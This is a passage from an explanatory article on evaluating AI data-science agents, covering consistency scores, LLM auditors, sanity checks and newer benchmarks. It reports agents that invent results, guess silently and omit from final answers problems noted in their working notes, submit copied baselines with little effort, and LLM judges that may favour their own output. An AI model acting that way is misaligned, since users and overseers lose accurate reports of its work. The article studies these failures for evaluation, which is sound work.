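Next, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. Where agents converged on a type of measure, the spread within that type fell by 80–99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the measure in the top reports. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. The results for trading volume support this explanation, since 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had had good reasons to prefer one measure, they would probably have switched mostly toward it.

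An analyst who sees several agents agree should therefore find out whether they had access to one another's work.

Agents might also vary too little, considering fewer approaches than experts do. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line. None used relative changes, which 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this difference. But Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex used about as wide a variety of methods as human teams, and that Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses per run as Codex. Whether agents are too uniform seems to depend on the task, the model and the instructions.

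### Choices that a fixed list misses

An evaluator who doesn't want to count defensible choices as errors has to know which choices each run made. The usual method is to list the expected choices and match each run's choices to the list. Bertran and colleagues did this, but a third of the 1,120 choices recorded in one set of soccer analyses were not on the list.

Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to build the list from the analyses themselves. A language model divides each script's lines into those that carry out a decision and those that don't. It then gives the same label to decisions that do the same thing, even if the scripts describe them differently. Finally, it groups the labels into forks, which are points where an analysis can take only one of several options. If one competent analyst could do two things in the same script, they belong to different forks. Throughout the process,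 people can inspect the code behind each label and correct the groupings.

The researchers applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses and 19 from the original human teams, and found 317 forks with 777 options. Of the forks that the most analyses reached, 60% were missing from the fixed list. Only 17 forks were both common and seriously contested. The way an analysis calculated its standard errors had the strongest link to whether it supported the hypothesis, and the treatment of players with no skin-tone rating was also linked to this. These links are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the choices at random.

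The total of 317 forks is unstable. When the researchers repeated the grouping stage on identical input, they got between about 281 and 317. But in a separate test with two complete builds, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build appeared again in the other. The common forks are therefore much more trustworthy than the rare ones.

ForkSCOPE also shows why evaluators need the code. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the written reports alone. If the shop's agent merges customer accounts without mentioning it, a reader of two conflicting reports may never learn why they differ.

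### How far to rely on an AI auditor

Both the list of choices and the audit depend on judgments by language models. Miao and colleagues' AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields then assessed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%), and the AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 (70%).

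The AI reviewer's agreement with the human majority is weaker than it looks, because most analyses pass, and two reviewers who passed analyses at random at the same rate would still agree more than 60% of the time. The human reviewers also agreed poorly with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the average pair of human reviewers scored 0.30, while the AI reviewer and the human majority scored 0.52. The AI reviewer's errors therefore explain only part of the disagreement, since experts also disagree about which analyses are defensible.

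These reviewers read structured summaries, so they could judge the method but not whether the code carried it out correctly. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, so it could check whether an agent had invented its results. But it didn't reliably catch a more basic error, found in fewer than 1% of the analyses, in which the agent confused the direction of the hypothesis and declared support when its estimate pointed the other way. The researchers corrected these cases with a simple program that compared the signs.

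The auditor also passed 82% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it uses, compared with 52–74% for the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, but some LLM judges favour their own output, and the study can't rule out that bias here.

AI auditors appear more useful for finding faulty code than for choosing between methods. In a second part of their study, Gao and Xiao had agents test whether the conclusions of ten published papers held up under other valid methods. AI reviewers found five errors serious enough to block the results and about 40 other major ones. One agent had called an invalid procedure a randomisation test.

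Two models judging which analytical options were valid agreed on only 221 of 334 options (66%). Such disagreement could change whether a paper's conclusion appeared to be supported. For one study, the main model chose a randomisation test, and none of 180 analyses supported the published conclusion. A second model preferred another test and found support in 38% of its analyses.

Some mistakes can be found without an auditor. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave Codex data with every column shuffled separately, which destroys any real relationship between columns. For the shop, this could mean shuffling the record of which of the 8,000 first-time buyers had used a discount code. The share who came back would then be about 21% with or without a code, apart from small random differences. An agent that still blamed the discount would be wrong,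 whatever method it had used.

Rewolinski and colleagues ran Codex 100 times on the real data and 100 times on the shuffled data for each of 11 datasets. Codex gave each answer as a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Even on shuffled data, it sometimes reported a strong relationship, either because it had misunderstood statistical significance or because it had tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

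On a question about California schools, the average answer from the real data was 55.8, a weak yes, but the answers overlapped too much with those from the shuffled data to be trusted. The test can miss mistakes, since an agent may recognise noise correctly and still mishandle real data. But it has a known right answer, which an audit of the original question lacks.

Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't work well. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. The correlation between its estimates and the actual results was only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

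### What a fair consistency score would leave out

A fair consistency score would ignore differences in wording, tiny differences caused by random numbers, and differences caused by defensible choices that the request left open. One way to handle the last kind is to group the runs by the choices they made and measure the spread within each group.

Suppose ten runs answer the manager's original question. Five include the cafés, and four of these report a fall of 15% while the fifth forgets the cancelled orders and reports 11%. The other five count only households and report a rise of 1%. The variance splits into two parts:

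Total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

59.04 = 57.76 + 1.28

About 98% of the variance comes from whether the agent included the cafés. The standard deviation is 7.7 percentage points over all ten runs but only 1.1 within the groups, and the one mistake causes all of the variation within the groups.

The evaluator should report the share of runs that fail the audit as a separate failure rate. If these runs were only removed, an agent that failed half the time and gave identical answers the other half would look perfectly consistent. The failure rate would also reveal an agent that makes the same mistake in every run.

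An evaluator could abuse this method by treating every difference as a choice. With 317 forks and 223 analyses, they could put nearly every analysis in its own group and find no spread. One safeguard, suggested by Gao and Xiao's work on the published papers, is to decide which options are valid before calculating any results. It also seems reasonable to excuse a choice only if the agent's report states it, because the manager can deal with two reports that define a repeat purchase differently only if she knows they do.

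The spread that the score leaves out is still useful. Miao and colleagues use it to calculate an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If only two of 100 acceptable analyses of the shop's data showed a fall as large as the one in the report, m would be 0.04. A small m-value means that most other acceptable analyses would have shown a smaller fall or none, but it doesn't make the report's result wrong.

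Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for the human analyses of the immigration data and found that 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the roughly 5% expected from typical analyses. The reference set of agent analyses cost about $100. Its main weakness is that it depends on which analyses the agents try and the AI reviewer accepts. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent had tried.

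For the shop's Monday report, the analyst needs only one definition. Once she and the manager have agreed to include the cafés, she can write that into the prompt, and any later run that leaves them out has failed. Pass^k is then a fair measure, because that choice is no longer up to the agent.

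## Whether the extra measures change the ranking of models, and how to combine them

After settling the definition, the analyst still has to choose a model. She could compare accuracy, consistency, speed, cost and rubric marks, but testing all of these takes time and money. If the models rank in the same order on every measure, she would make the same choice using accuracy alone.

To check whether the extra measures change the ranking of models, researchers usually use a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

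### Reweighting reasoning, code and result

*DSAEval* provides the best evidence that extra marks add little. Its overall score is a weighted sum of marks for reasoning, code and result. The developers re-ranked their 13 models under 66 sets of weights, covering every way to split 100% among the three marks in multiples of ten. The median rank correlation with the standard ranking was 0.989, and the lowest was 0.940, even including the sets that put all the weight on one mark.

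In this test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first under 60 sets of weights, and MiMo-V2-Pro came first under the six that gave code the most weight. MiMo-V2-Pro's wins conflict with the benchmark's own tables of average marks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads on reasoning, code and result with both judges. If those tables are right, no set of weights could put another model first.

The test does make the marks look somewhat more alike than they are, because the standard ranking already contains all three. Ranking the models by code alone and by result alone gives a correlation of about 0.92. Two weak models come last on everything, which pushes the figure up, and without them it is about 0.87. The changes are largest among models of similar quality:

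| Model | Code mark | Result mark |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.61 (3rd) | 6.64 (5th) |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 8.54 (4th) | 6.60 (6th) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8.44 (5th) | 6.70 (4th) |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.40 (6th) | 6.78 (3rd) |

Five of the six pairs of models in this table reverse order between the two marks. But the four models are only about 0.2 points apart on either mark, so a buyer who picked the wrong one would lose very little.

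A more serious problem is that the same two LLM judges gave all three marks in response to a single prompt. A judge that rates a report's conclusion highly may also mark its reasoning generously, so the three marks could agree because of the judges rather than the models. Using a different judge for each mark, and hiding the report from the one that marks the code, would test this.

The reweighting also leaves out time and money, which *DSAEval* reports separately and on which different models lead. MiMo-V2-Pro had the best balance of speed and quality, GPT-5.2 used few tokens and steps for its score, and MiMo-V2-Flash was the best value. So the stable ranking is good evidence that a buyer can ignore the exact weights of the three marks, but not that she can ignore the price.

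### An early test of four measures

In *LLM4DS*, Nascimento, Guimaraes and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring success, code speed, output quality and consistency together. They used "consistency" to mean steady success across task types and difficulty levels, not across repeated runs.

The researchers took 100 problems from StrataScratch, a website of data science interview questions. Of these, 35 were analytical, 35 were on algorithms and 30 were on charts, with almost equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. Each assistant had up to three attempts at a problem, and after a failure the researchers typed "Not worked" or "Wrong answer". The website checked the code, timed the analytical solutions and compared charts with the expected ones.

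| Assistant | Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | o1-preview | 72% |
| Claude | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% |
| Perplexity Labs | Llama-3.1-70B | 66% |
| Microsoft Copilot | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% |

Success rates differed significantly overall (p = 0.038), but the only significant pairwise difference was between ChatGPT and Copilot. Running time (p = 0.87) and chart similarity (p = 0.84) did not differ significantly. Taken at face value, these results mean that only success was worth measuring.

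But the study had little chance of detecting a difference in speed. Copilot solved just 17 analytical problems, and the study compared times only on those that all four assistants had solved. The statistical test also didn't pair times from the same problem. If one assistant's scripts take 1 second on an easy problem and 10 seconds on a hard one, and another's take 1.2 and 12, the second assistant is 20% slower on both, but the much larger difference between the problems hides this. A paired test would have been more sensitive, and the researchers did use one for the success rates.

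ChatGPT solved the most problems and had the slowest median time, while Claude had the fastest. With at most 17 problems, this pattern could easily be due to chance. The study found no evidence that speed adds anything, but it is too small to rule that out.

### Measures that disagree

Ni and colleagues found mostly weak correlations among their measures. For example, response length had correlations of at most 0.30 with running time, similarity of wording between runs, and whether the code ran elsewhere. They conclude that their measures are not redundant, but at least one pair is, since the ratio of input to output length in words has a correlation of 0.96 with the same ratio in tokens.

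A weak correlation with accuracy doesn't make a measure useful, since a coin toss would also correlate weakly with accuracy. These correlations also appear to describe single responses, while a buyer compares models. Suppose one model writes long reports and is right 80% of the time, and another writes short ones and is right 60% of the time. Length might be unrelated to accuracy within each model, yet ranking the two models by length would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Ni and colleagues leave the ranking of models to future work.

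Actual reversals in the ranking are better evidence. In *DSEffi-Bench*, Kimi-K2.5 solved the fewest tasks of the leading general-purpose models but had the highest speed score. For most models, though, higher accuracy came with higher speed.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, shows a different kind of reversal. It ranks 16 systems on six success rates, some for all tasks and some for a single type or level of difficulty. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads on five of the six but comes third on customer support, where the leader is Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranks only twelfth overall. A company choosing a support agent by overall score could easily make the wrong choice. A buyer may sometimes learn more from splitting accuracy by type of task than from adding a new measure.

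Some reversals in rank will be noise. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined public results for agents and found that when ranks are close, the results are often too uncertain to name a winner. If one model leads by half a point on accuracy and another by half a point on speed, the two may not really differ on either.

### One score for accuracy and consistency

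When measures rank models differently, a buyer has to decide how much weight to give each measure. In a study published in May 2026, Łabędzki and colleagues combined accuracy and consistency into a single score, which they call Business utility.

The simulated supply chain moves everyday goods from producers through a wholesaler to shops and customers. Some producers deliver bad batches of certain products, but nothing in the data labels these batches. The agent gets data only on the effects, such as lower demand and changes in the shops' orders, and has to list the combinations of producer and product that caused them.

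The score for a run is the Jaccard index, applied here to lists of combinations instead of words. If four combinations are at fault and the agent names three of them plus one that is not, the two lists contain five different combinations between them and share three, so the score is 0.6.

The researchers tested 15 configurations from eight families of models, mostly the same models at low and high reasoning effort. They ran each configuration five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 300 runs.

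| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Raw data, short prompt, strong signal | 0.41 |
| The same, with redundant tables added | 0.40 |
| The same as the first, with an unambiguous prompt | 0.39 |
| A different simulation with a weaker signal | 0.23 |

Only the weaker signal clearly changed the average. The task has one right answer, and some runs got a perfect score, so differences between runs were errors rather than defensible choices. Penalizing them is therefore fair here, though it wouldn't always be for the marketing manager's original request.

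The formula is:

Business utility = mean score × e^(−2.25 × CV^0.88)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Suppose one agent has a mean score of 0.80 and a CV of 0.25. Its mean is multiplied by e^(−2.25 × 0.25^0.88), which is about 0.51, giving a utility of about 0.41. A second agent has a mean of 0.70 and a CV of 0.05, so its multiplier is about 0.85 and its utility is about 0.60. The second agent ranks higher despite its lower mean because its scores vary less.

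These are some of the study's results, averaged over the four conditions, with ranks in brackets:

| Configuration | Mean score | CV | Business utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 0.87 (1st) | 0.12 | 0.70 (1st) |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 0.65 (2nd) | 0.37 | 0.28 (3rd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.26 | 0.35 (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.46 (4th) | 0.34 | 0.25 (4th) |
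| GPT-5.4 mini, extra-high effort | 0.43 (5th) | 0.81 | 0.09 (9th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 0.10 (14th) | 2.00 | 0.002 (14th) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort has a CV of 2 under every condition, the highest possible with five runs, so it must have scored zero in four of the five runs each time.

Averaged over all 15 configurations, the mean score was 0.36 and the utility was 0.15. Łabędzki and colleagues conclude that average scores overstate how ready agents are for practical use. That is probably true, but the size of the drop from score to utility depends on their formula for utility.

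The new score also changes the ranking only slightly. GPT-5.4 mini drops four places, but the rank correlation between mean score and utility is about 0.95, within the range found in *DSAEval*'s reweighting test. Part of this agreement comes from the formula itself, which uses the mean twice, as a multiplier and as the divisor of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.2, an agent with a mean of 0.8 has a utility of 0.41, while one with a mean of 0.4 has a utility of 0.12, less than a third as much.

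### What the formula assumes

The constants 2.25 and 0.88 come from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. The 2.25 means that a loss weighs a little over twice as much as an equal gain, and the 0.88 means that each further loss hurts slightly less than the one before. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated both numbers from choices about money, and there is no particular reason why the same values should describe how a manager feels about an inconsistent sales report. Łabędzki and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their score depends on these values.

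The choice can decide which agent wins. Here are the two agents from the worked example with smaller values in place of 2.25:

| Constant | Mean 0.80, CV 0.25 | Mean 0.70, CV 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The first agent leads when the constant is below about 0.6. An analyst who checks every report might reasonably want a low value, since an occasional bad run only wastes some of her time.

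The gap between models also depends on whether utility is calculated before or after averaging. The researchers calculated it for each condition and then averaged the four results, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort well ahead of GPT-5.2. Putting the average scores and average CVs into the formula instead would give both models about 0.25.

Five runs are also too few to estimate the CV well. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 in 90% of its runs and fails completely in the rest. In about 59% of five-run tests it won't fail, so its CV will be zero and its utility 0.90. In another 33% it will fail once, and its utility will be 0.21. Its true utility, over a large number of runs, is 0.34. The average utility over many five-run tests would be about 0.61, so removing the error would require more runs per condition, not more conditions.

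Most of the researchers work for deepsense.ai, which sells AI services, including custom benchmarks, and so has a commercial interest in the idea that average scores aren't enough to choose a model. That is a reason to check whether the results hold elsewhere, though not to dismiss them, especially as the benchmark's data are public. The company has since applied the same formula to eight models, including several newer ones, on ten tasks with five runs each. Claude Fable 5 had the highest mean score (0.50, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.6 Sol), but GPT-5.6 Sol came first after the adjustment, with 0.46 to 0.42. The two means are nearly equal, however, and the change in first place depends on the same constants and the same small number of runs per task.

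How results are combined can matter even when they all come from one kind of measurement. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared eight systems on GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks that test whether agents can make existing software faster. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent reaches the speed of a reference solution. SWE-fficiency takes a harmonic mean, an average that very low values pull down sharply.

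Suppose one agent matches the reference speed on one script and reaches 10% of it on another, while a second agent reaches 70% on both. The first agent ranks higher if we count the scripts that match the reference speed (one versus none), but the second ranks higher if we take the harmonic mean of each agent's relative speeds (0.70 versus 0.18).

The official rankings of GSO and SWE-fficiency had a correlation of 0.45. Scoring the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule raised the correlation to 0.76, and scoring the available GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule lowered it to 0.24. The agents' code was the same each time. With only eight systems, these correlations are imprecise, but the changes are large enough that a benchmark's maker should have to justify its scoring rule.

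### Reporting separate scores

The alternative is a profile, which gives each measure its own score and leaves readers to weigh them. Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures of reliability. They also calculate an overall average, but they call the choices behind it subjective and advise users to look at the measures that matter most for their purpose. For creative work, for example, they suggest leaving out whether an agent takes the same steps each time. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science agents that build predictive models, reports its main ranking separately from how often runs finish and how much their results vary.

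A profile can be enough to make a choice. In the supply-chain study, GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort had both the highest mean score and the lowest CV, so it would rank first under any formula that rewards accuracy and consistency. If it were too expensive, only two candidates would be left, because Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort beats every other remaining configuration on both measures except GPT-5.2, which is more accurate but less consistent. The buyer would need to weigh accuracy against consistency only for those two, and could do so knowing what the agent is for.

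She can also set a minimum for each measure. Rabanser and colleagues propose this for consistency and safety before an organisation lets an agent work unsupervised. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. For the shop's Monday report, the minimum could be a success rate of about 98%, which allows one wrong report a year. That number is also a choice, but the analyst can explain it to the manager much more easily than an exponent of 0.88. A minimum also prevents a strength, such as a low price, from making up for a serious weakness, such as wrong figures.

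In a profile of twelve scores, most sellers can find one on which their model leads. If two models were equally good and the twelve measures were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one difference looked significant at the usual 5% level. A buyer can guard against this by deciding which measures count before seeing the results.

Some uses require a single number. A leaderboard has to rank models, and reinforcement learning requires one reward for each attempt. The evaluator can still publish the separate scores next to the combined one, as Łabędzki and colleagues do, so a buyer who thinks 2.25 is too harsh can choose another value.

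## Why tasks that resemble analysts' work are hard to build

However an evaluator combines the scores, they apply only to the tasks in the benchmark. If those tasks are tidier than the analyst's work, a model could score highest on every measure and still handle the marketing manager's request badly. More realistic tasks would address this, but making a task vaguer and longer, as real work is, also makes it harder to grade.

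The kitchenware shop's request can take several forms:

| Request | What a grader needs |
|---|---|
| "By what percentage did completed orders from returning customers, trade accounts included, fall from one March–May to the next?" | One number and a tolerance |
| "How much did repeat purchases fall last spring?" | Every acceptable definition, with a number for each |
| "Why did repeat purchases fall last spring?" | An expert, or a rubric that covers every defensible explanation |
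| The same question, followed by thirty more during the week | All of this for each answer, and a rule for answers that build on earlier mistakes |

For *DSAEval*, two experts checked 2,421 questions drafted by models and rejected 1,780 (74%). One ground for rejection was that a question was "overly vague". The total covers all grounds, and some of the questions were probably just badly drafted. Even so, the manager's request would very likely have been rejected, although *DSAEval* accepts a range of methods and uses language models as judges.

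Newer benchmarks tend to make one aspect of the work realistic and keep the others precise enough to grade.

### Ambiguity with a hidden answer

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Martell and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks ambiguous while keeping automatic grading. It takes precise prediction tasks, removes one piece of information from each, and keeps the original scoring program. Each task therefore has a precise version and an ambiguous one, and the difference between an agent's two scores shows how much the missing information lowers its score.

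In 51 tasks from *DSBench*, the instructions leave out what to predict. The original instruction in one task was to predict the number of bikes people would rent, stored in a column called "count". The researchers renamed this column "val_1", added a decoy column called "val_2", and changed the instruction to "predict value", though only predictions of val_1 can score well.

A decoy full of random numbers would be easy to spot, so the researchers gave it the same values as the true column in a different order. Suppose the task is to predict spending, and three customers spent €10, €40 and €90. The decoy also contains 10, 40 and 90, but which customer gets which value depends on features that have little to do with spending, such as the weekday they signed up. The researchers then added noise until both columns were about equally easy to predict, although they didn't get a close match in every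 task.

Another 61 tasks omit how the grader will score the predictions. These tasks come from MLE-bench, a benchmark built on Kaggle's machine-learning competitions. In one, the agent has to identify aerial photos that contain a cactus, but the prompt no longer makes clear whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

The researchers tested five agents. In one condition, the agent could ask a single question of up to 50 words before it built a model, and another language model gave a truthful answer. These are the results for the tasks with two possible targets, on a scale from 0 to 1:

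| Agent | Precise task | Ambiguous task | Ambiguous task, one question allowed | Predicted the wrong column when it couldn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% |

The files contain almost no clue about which column is right, so guessing would produce error rates of around half. An agent's score on the ambiguous tasks therefore depends partly on luck, and GPT-5.4's drop from third place to joint last is weak evidence that it handles ambiguity worse than the others.

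More worryingly, no agent flagged the problem in more than 4% of its final answers, even when it had acknowledged the problem in its working notes. A file of predictions for the wrong column looks just like a file for the right one, so a user would have no reason to check.

Guessing lowered scores less when only the scoring rule was missing, by 0.04 to 0.09 points. But in 8–49% of those runs, depending on the agent, the agent made little attempt at the task and submitted something like a copied baseline or the same prediction for every row.

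Asking one question recovered much of the loss, but the agents were poor at judging when to ask. When the prompt encouraged questions, they also asked them on precise tasks, often about trivial things. On the tasks with two targets, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style.

A prompt that discouraged questions worked very well on the same tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which asked questions about 94% of the ambiguous versions and none of the precise ones. On the tasks with a missing scoring rule, however, the same prompt stopped GPT-5.4 from asking any questions. No combination of agent and prompt worked well on both sets of tasks.

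Stoisser and colleagues added this ambiguity deliberately, so a single question always resolves it, whereas the marketing manager's request leaves several choices open at once. Their experiment is good evidence that agents guess silently, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary work.

### Thirty requests in one session

Real analyses also last longer than most benchmark tasks. A manager might read the first figure, ask for another, change a definition and later want to return to the old one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep track of such changes.

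Their benchmark has 68 tasks with an average of 33 requests each. The agent works in one notebook throughout, so its earlier code and results remain available. In the shop's case, part of a session might look like this:

| Request | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 3. "Count a second order as a repeat purchase if it comes within 90 days." | Set a definition |
| 9. "Leave out the trade accounts from now on." | Change the data for all later requests |
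| 14. "What would the rate be with a 60-day limit?" | Use 60 days for this answer only |
| 15. "Now give me the rate for each month." | Go back to 90 days |
| 22. "Compare that with the rates before we dropped the trade accounts." | Restore an earlier version and combine it with the current one |

On average, a request depends on results from 11.3 requests earlier, so an agent can't rely on only the last few messages.

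The tasks come from 77 Kaggle notebooks. The researchers converted three into tasks by hand, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex used these as examples to convert the rest. Experts reviewed every task and reran its reference code. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judges whether each answer matches the reference, and its judgments matched human ones in 93% of the cases that people checked.

| Model | Average accuracy |
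|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% |

Accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a session than in the first. Small mistakes can cause a large drop if they persist. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a lasting mistake at each request, such as leaving duplicate customers in a table it will keep using. After 33 requests, the chance that it has made none is 0.98³³, or about 51%.

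The errors fit this explanation. Losing track of the analysis over time accounted for between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of wrong answers. The largest group were cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Forgetting what the user had said was less common. Agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, which probably gave them fewer chances to notice earlier mistakes.

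Xu and colleagues then cleared the notebook's memory partway through sessions, so the agent had to rebuild its tables from the conversation. The reset slightly helped sessions that were going badly and considerably hurt those that were going well. The researchers suggest that it removes accumulated errors from bad sessions and useful work from good ones.

That may be true, but some of this pattern would appear even if resetting had no effect. The researchers grouped the sessions by their accuracy without a reset, using the same requests as in the comparison. Some sessions in the lowest group were there through bad luck and would have done better on any second attempt, while some in the highest group would have done worse. Running every session a second time without a reset would show how much of the difference is due to luck.

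These tasks are realistically long, but their requests are less vague than real ones. The researchers wrote questions with numerical answers instead of requests for charts, corrected ambiguous wording, and dropped tasks they couldn't make clear. They also checked that each request still had only one possible answer. At request 15 in the example, a human analyst might well ask whether the manager still wants the 60-day limit, whereas an agent in the benchmark has to know that such a change was temporary.

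### Real desktops and websites

An analyst's work also involves finding the data and moving between programs. The survey of 34 evaluation tools found none that required agents to acquire data, but two benchmarks now do.

*DSAgentBench* gives an agent a computer running Ubuntu, with a code editor, Jupyter notebooks, a terminal and a web browser. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard and can take at most 15 actions. It sees a screenshot after each action, and in one condition it also gets a list of the buttons and other elements on the screen. A program checks the files the agent produces, and a language model helps judge charts in about a tenth of the tasks.

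There are 275 tasks. These results are for the condition with the list of screen elements. Three people did the tasks in the same environment and under the same scoring rules:

| Agent | All tasks | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.70% | 47.82% |
| GPT-5 | 29.81% | 26.08% |
| GPT-4o | 24.54% | 13.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.21% | 8.33% |
| Three people | 85.09% | 73.91% |

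The open-source agents, which had only screenshots, succeeded at most 1% of the time. In 97–98% of their failures, they couldn't match their instructions to what was on the screen, for example when they had to open the terminal. The stronger agents more often got past this step and then made mistakes in the code or reasoning.

So the benchmark measures computer control as well as data science, and for weaker agents it measures mostly computer control. This makes the low scores hard to interpret. An agent in a sandbox can read a file with one line of code, without finding the right window. Clicking through a desktop resembles how people work, but a company that adopts an agent may never need it to do so.

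The 15-action limit also looks strict. Raising it to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.54% to 25.81%, but this test appears to have used GPT-4o, which has the same starting figure. A more capable or more careful agent might gain more from the higher limit.

The tasks are precise. In one, the agent must calculate a phone's "efficiency ratio", which the task defines as battery power times talk time, divided by weight. An analyst would usually have to decide how to define efficiency. The task also specifies the chart to draw and the format of the answer.

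WebDS has agents gather data from the web in 870 tasks across 29 websites. For the shop, a similar task might be to find out whether rival shops cut their prices last spring. These tasks are also hard to grade because websites change. If a rival corrects its price list, the reference answer becomes wrong. Evaluators can save a copy of each site, but then the agent no longer has to deal with missing pages or judge whether the information is current.

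### Public notebooks and contamination

Most of these benchmarks depend on public material. LongDS-Bench, DSBench and MLE-bench draw on Kaggle, while DS-1000 and DSEffi-Bench come from Stack Overflow. These sites offer real problems with working solutions, which saves benchmark makers a great deal of time. But models train on text from the web, so they may already have seen both. Benchmark makers prefer the most popular notebooks, which are probably also the most widely copied.

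Rewriting problems can help keep models from relying on memorized answers. Codex-002's score fell sharply on the altered exercises in DS-1000. Benchmark makers can also use recent notebooks or posts, as IDA-Bench did, but the next generation of models may have trained on them. They can keep the answers secret too, although Ye recovered some of DABstep's answers from public sources.

A common compromise is to write new questions about old data. For *DSAgentBench*, experts did this with datasets from GitHub, Kaggle and other public collections. A model may know such a dataset well without having seen the answer to the new question.

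Xu and colleagues tested how well this worked for their benchmark. They first measured the share of word sequences in the tasks that also appeared in the source notebooks. For example, the sentence "orders from returning customers fell" has three sequences of three words: "orders from returning", "from returning customers" and "returning customers fell". If a notebook contains two of them, the overlap is 67%. They found little overlap.

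They also gave models the questions without the data, and accuracy was close to zero. This is much better than on the older benchmarks DSGym tested, where models could answer many questions without the files.

Both tests help rule out memorised answers, but neither can rule out other help from memory. A model that has read a winning notebook may remember that one column contains errors or that a particular method works well. It would still need the data to calculate the answer, so it would fail the test without files, but it would have an advantage over a model that had never seen the notebook. New data from a private source would avoid this problem, at least until someone published it.

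### Expert time and confidential data

Four experts spent a total of about 400 hours over three months writing the 275 tasks in *DSAgentBench*, or nearly an hour and a half per task. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $30,000. A second person then ran and reviewed each task, and 14% needed changes before both people approved them. This check is important because answer keys often contain errors.

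Longer tasks probably take more work to build, because each request needs its own answer and a mistake in one can affect all the later ones. Builders also discard more material. Xu and colleagues selected 256 notebooks but kept only 77 after running them, in part because some had large datasets or long calculations. Stoisser and colleagues left out MLE-bench tasks with more than 50 gigabytes of data. Excluding such tasks is a reasonable way to save money, but large files are common in companies, and an agent may do worse on them.

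Companies have plenty of realistic tasks but can rarely publish them. The shop's order files, for example, contain names, addresses and prices agreed with cafés. Removing the names would protect customers, but it might also hide that two accounts belong to the same person, which a good analyst should notice. *DSAgentBench* used only data with clearly open licences. Xu and colleagues admit that public notebooks may not represent companies' own analyses.

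A company could keep its data private and publish only the scores. This would lower the risk of contamination, but outsiders couldn't check the answers or tell whether the questions resembled their own work. DABstep is a partial exception, but Adyen had to turn its analysts' questions into ones with a single answer.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by testing for itself whether a model can do its work. In *How close is AI to taking my job* (early 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposed collecting tasks that people do regularly, trying AI on them, and repeating the test as models improve. The models failed every task in the first attempt.

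Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round in October. Six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. The models had no human help, but they had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get.

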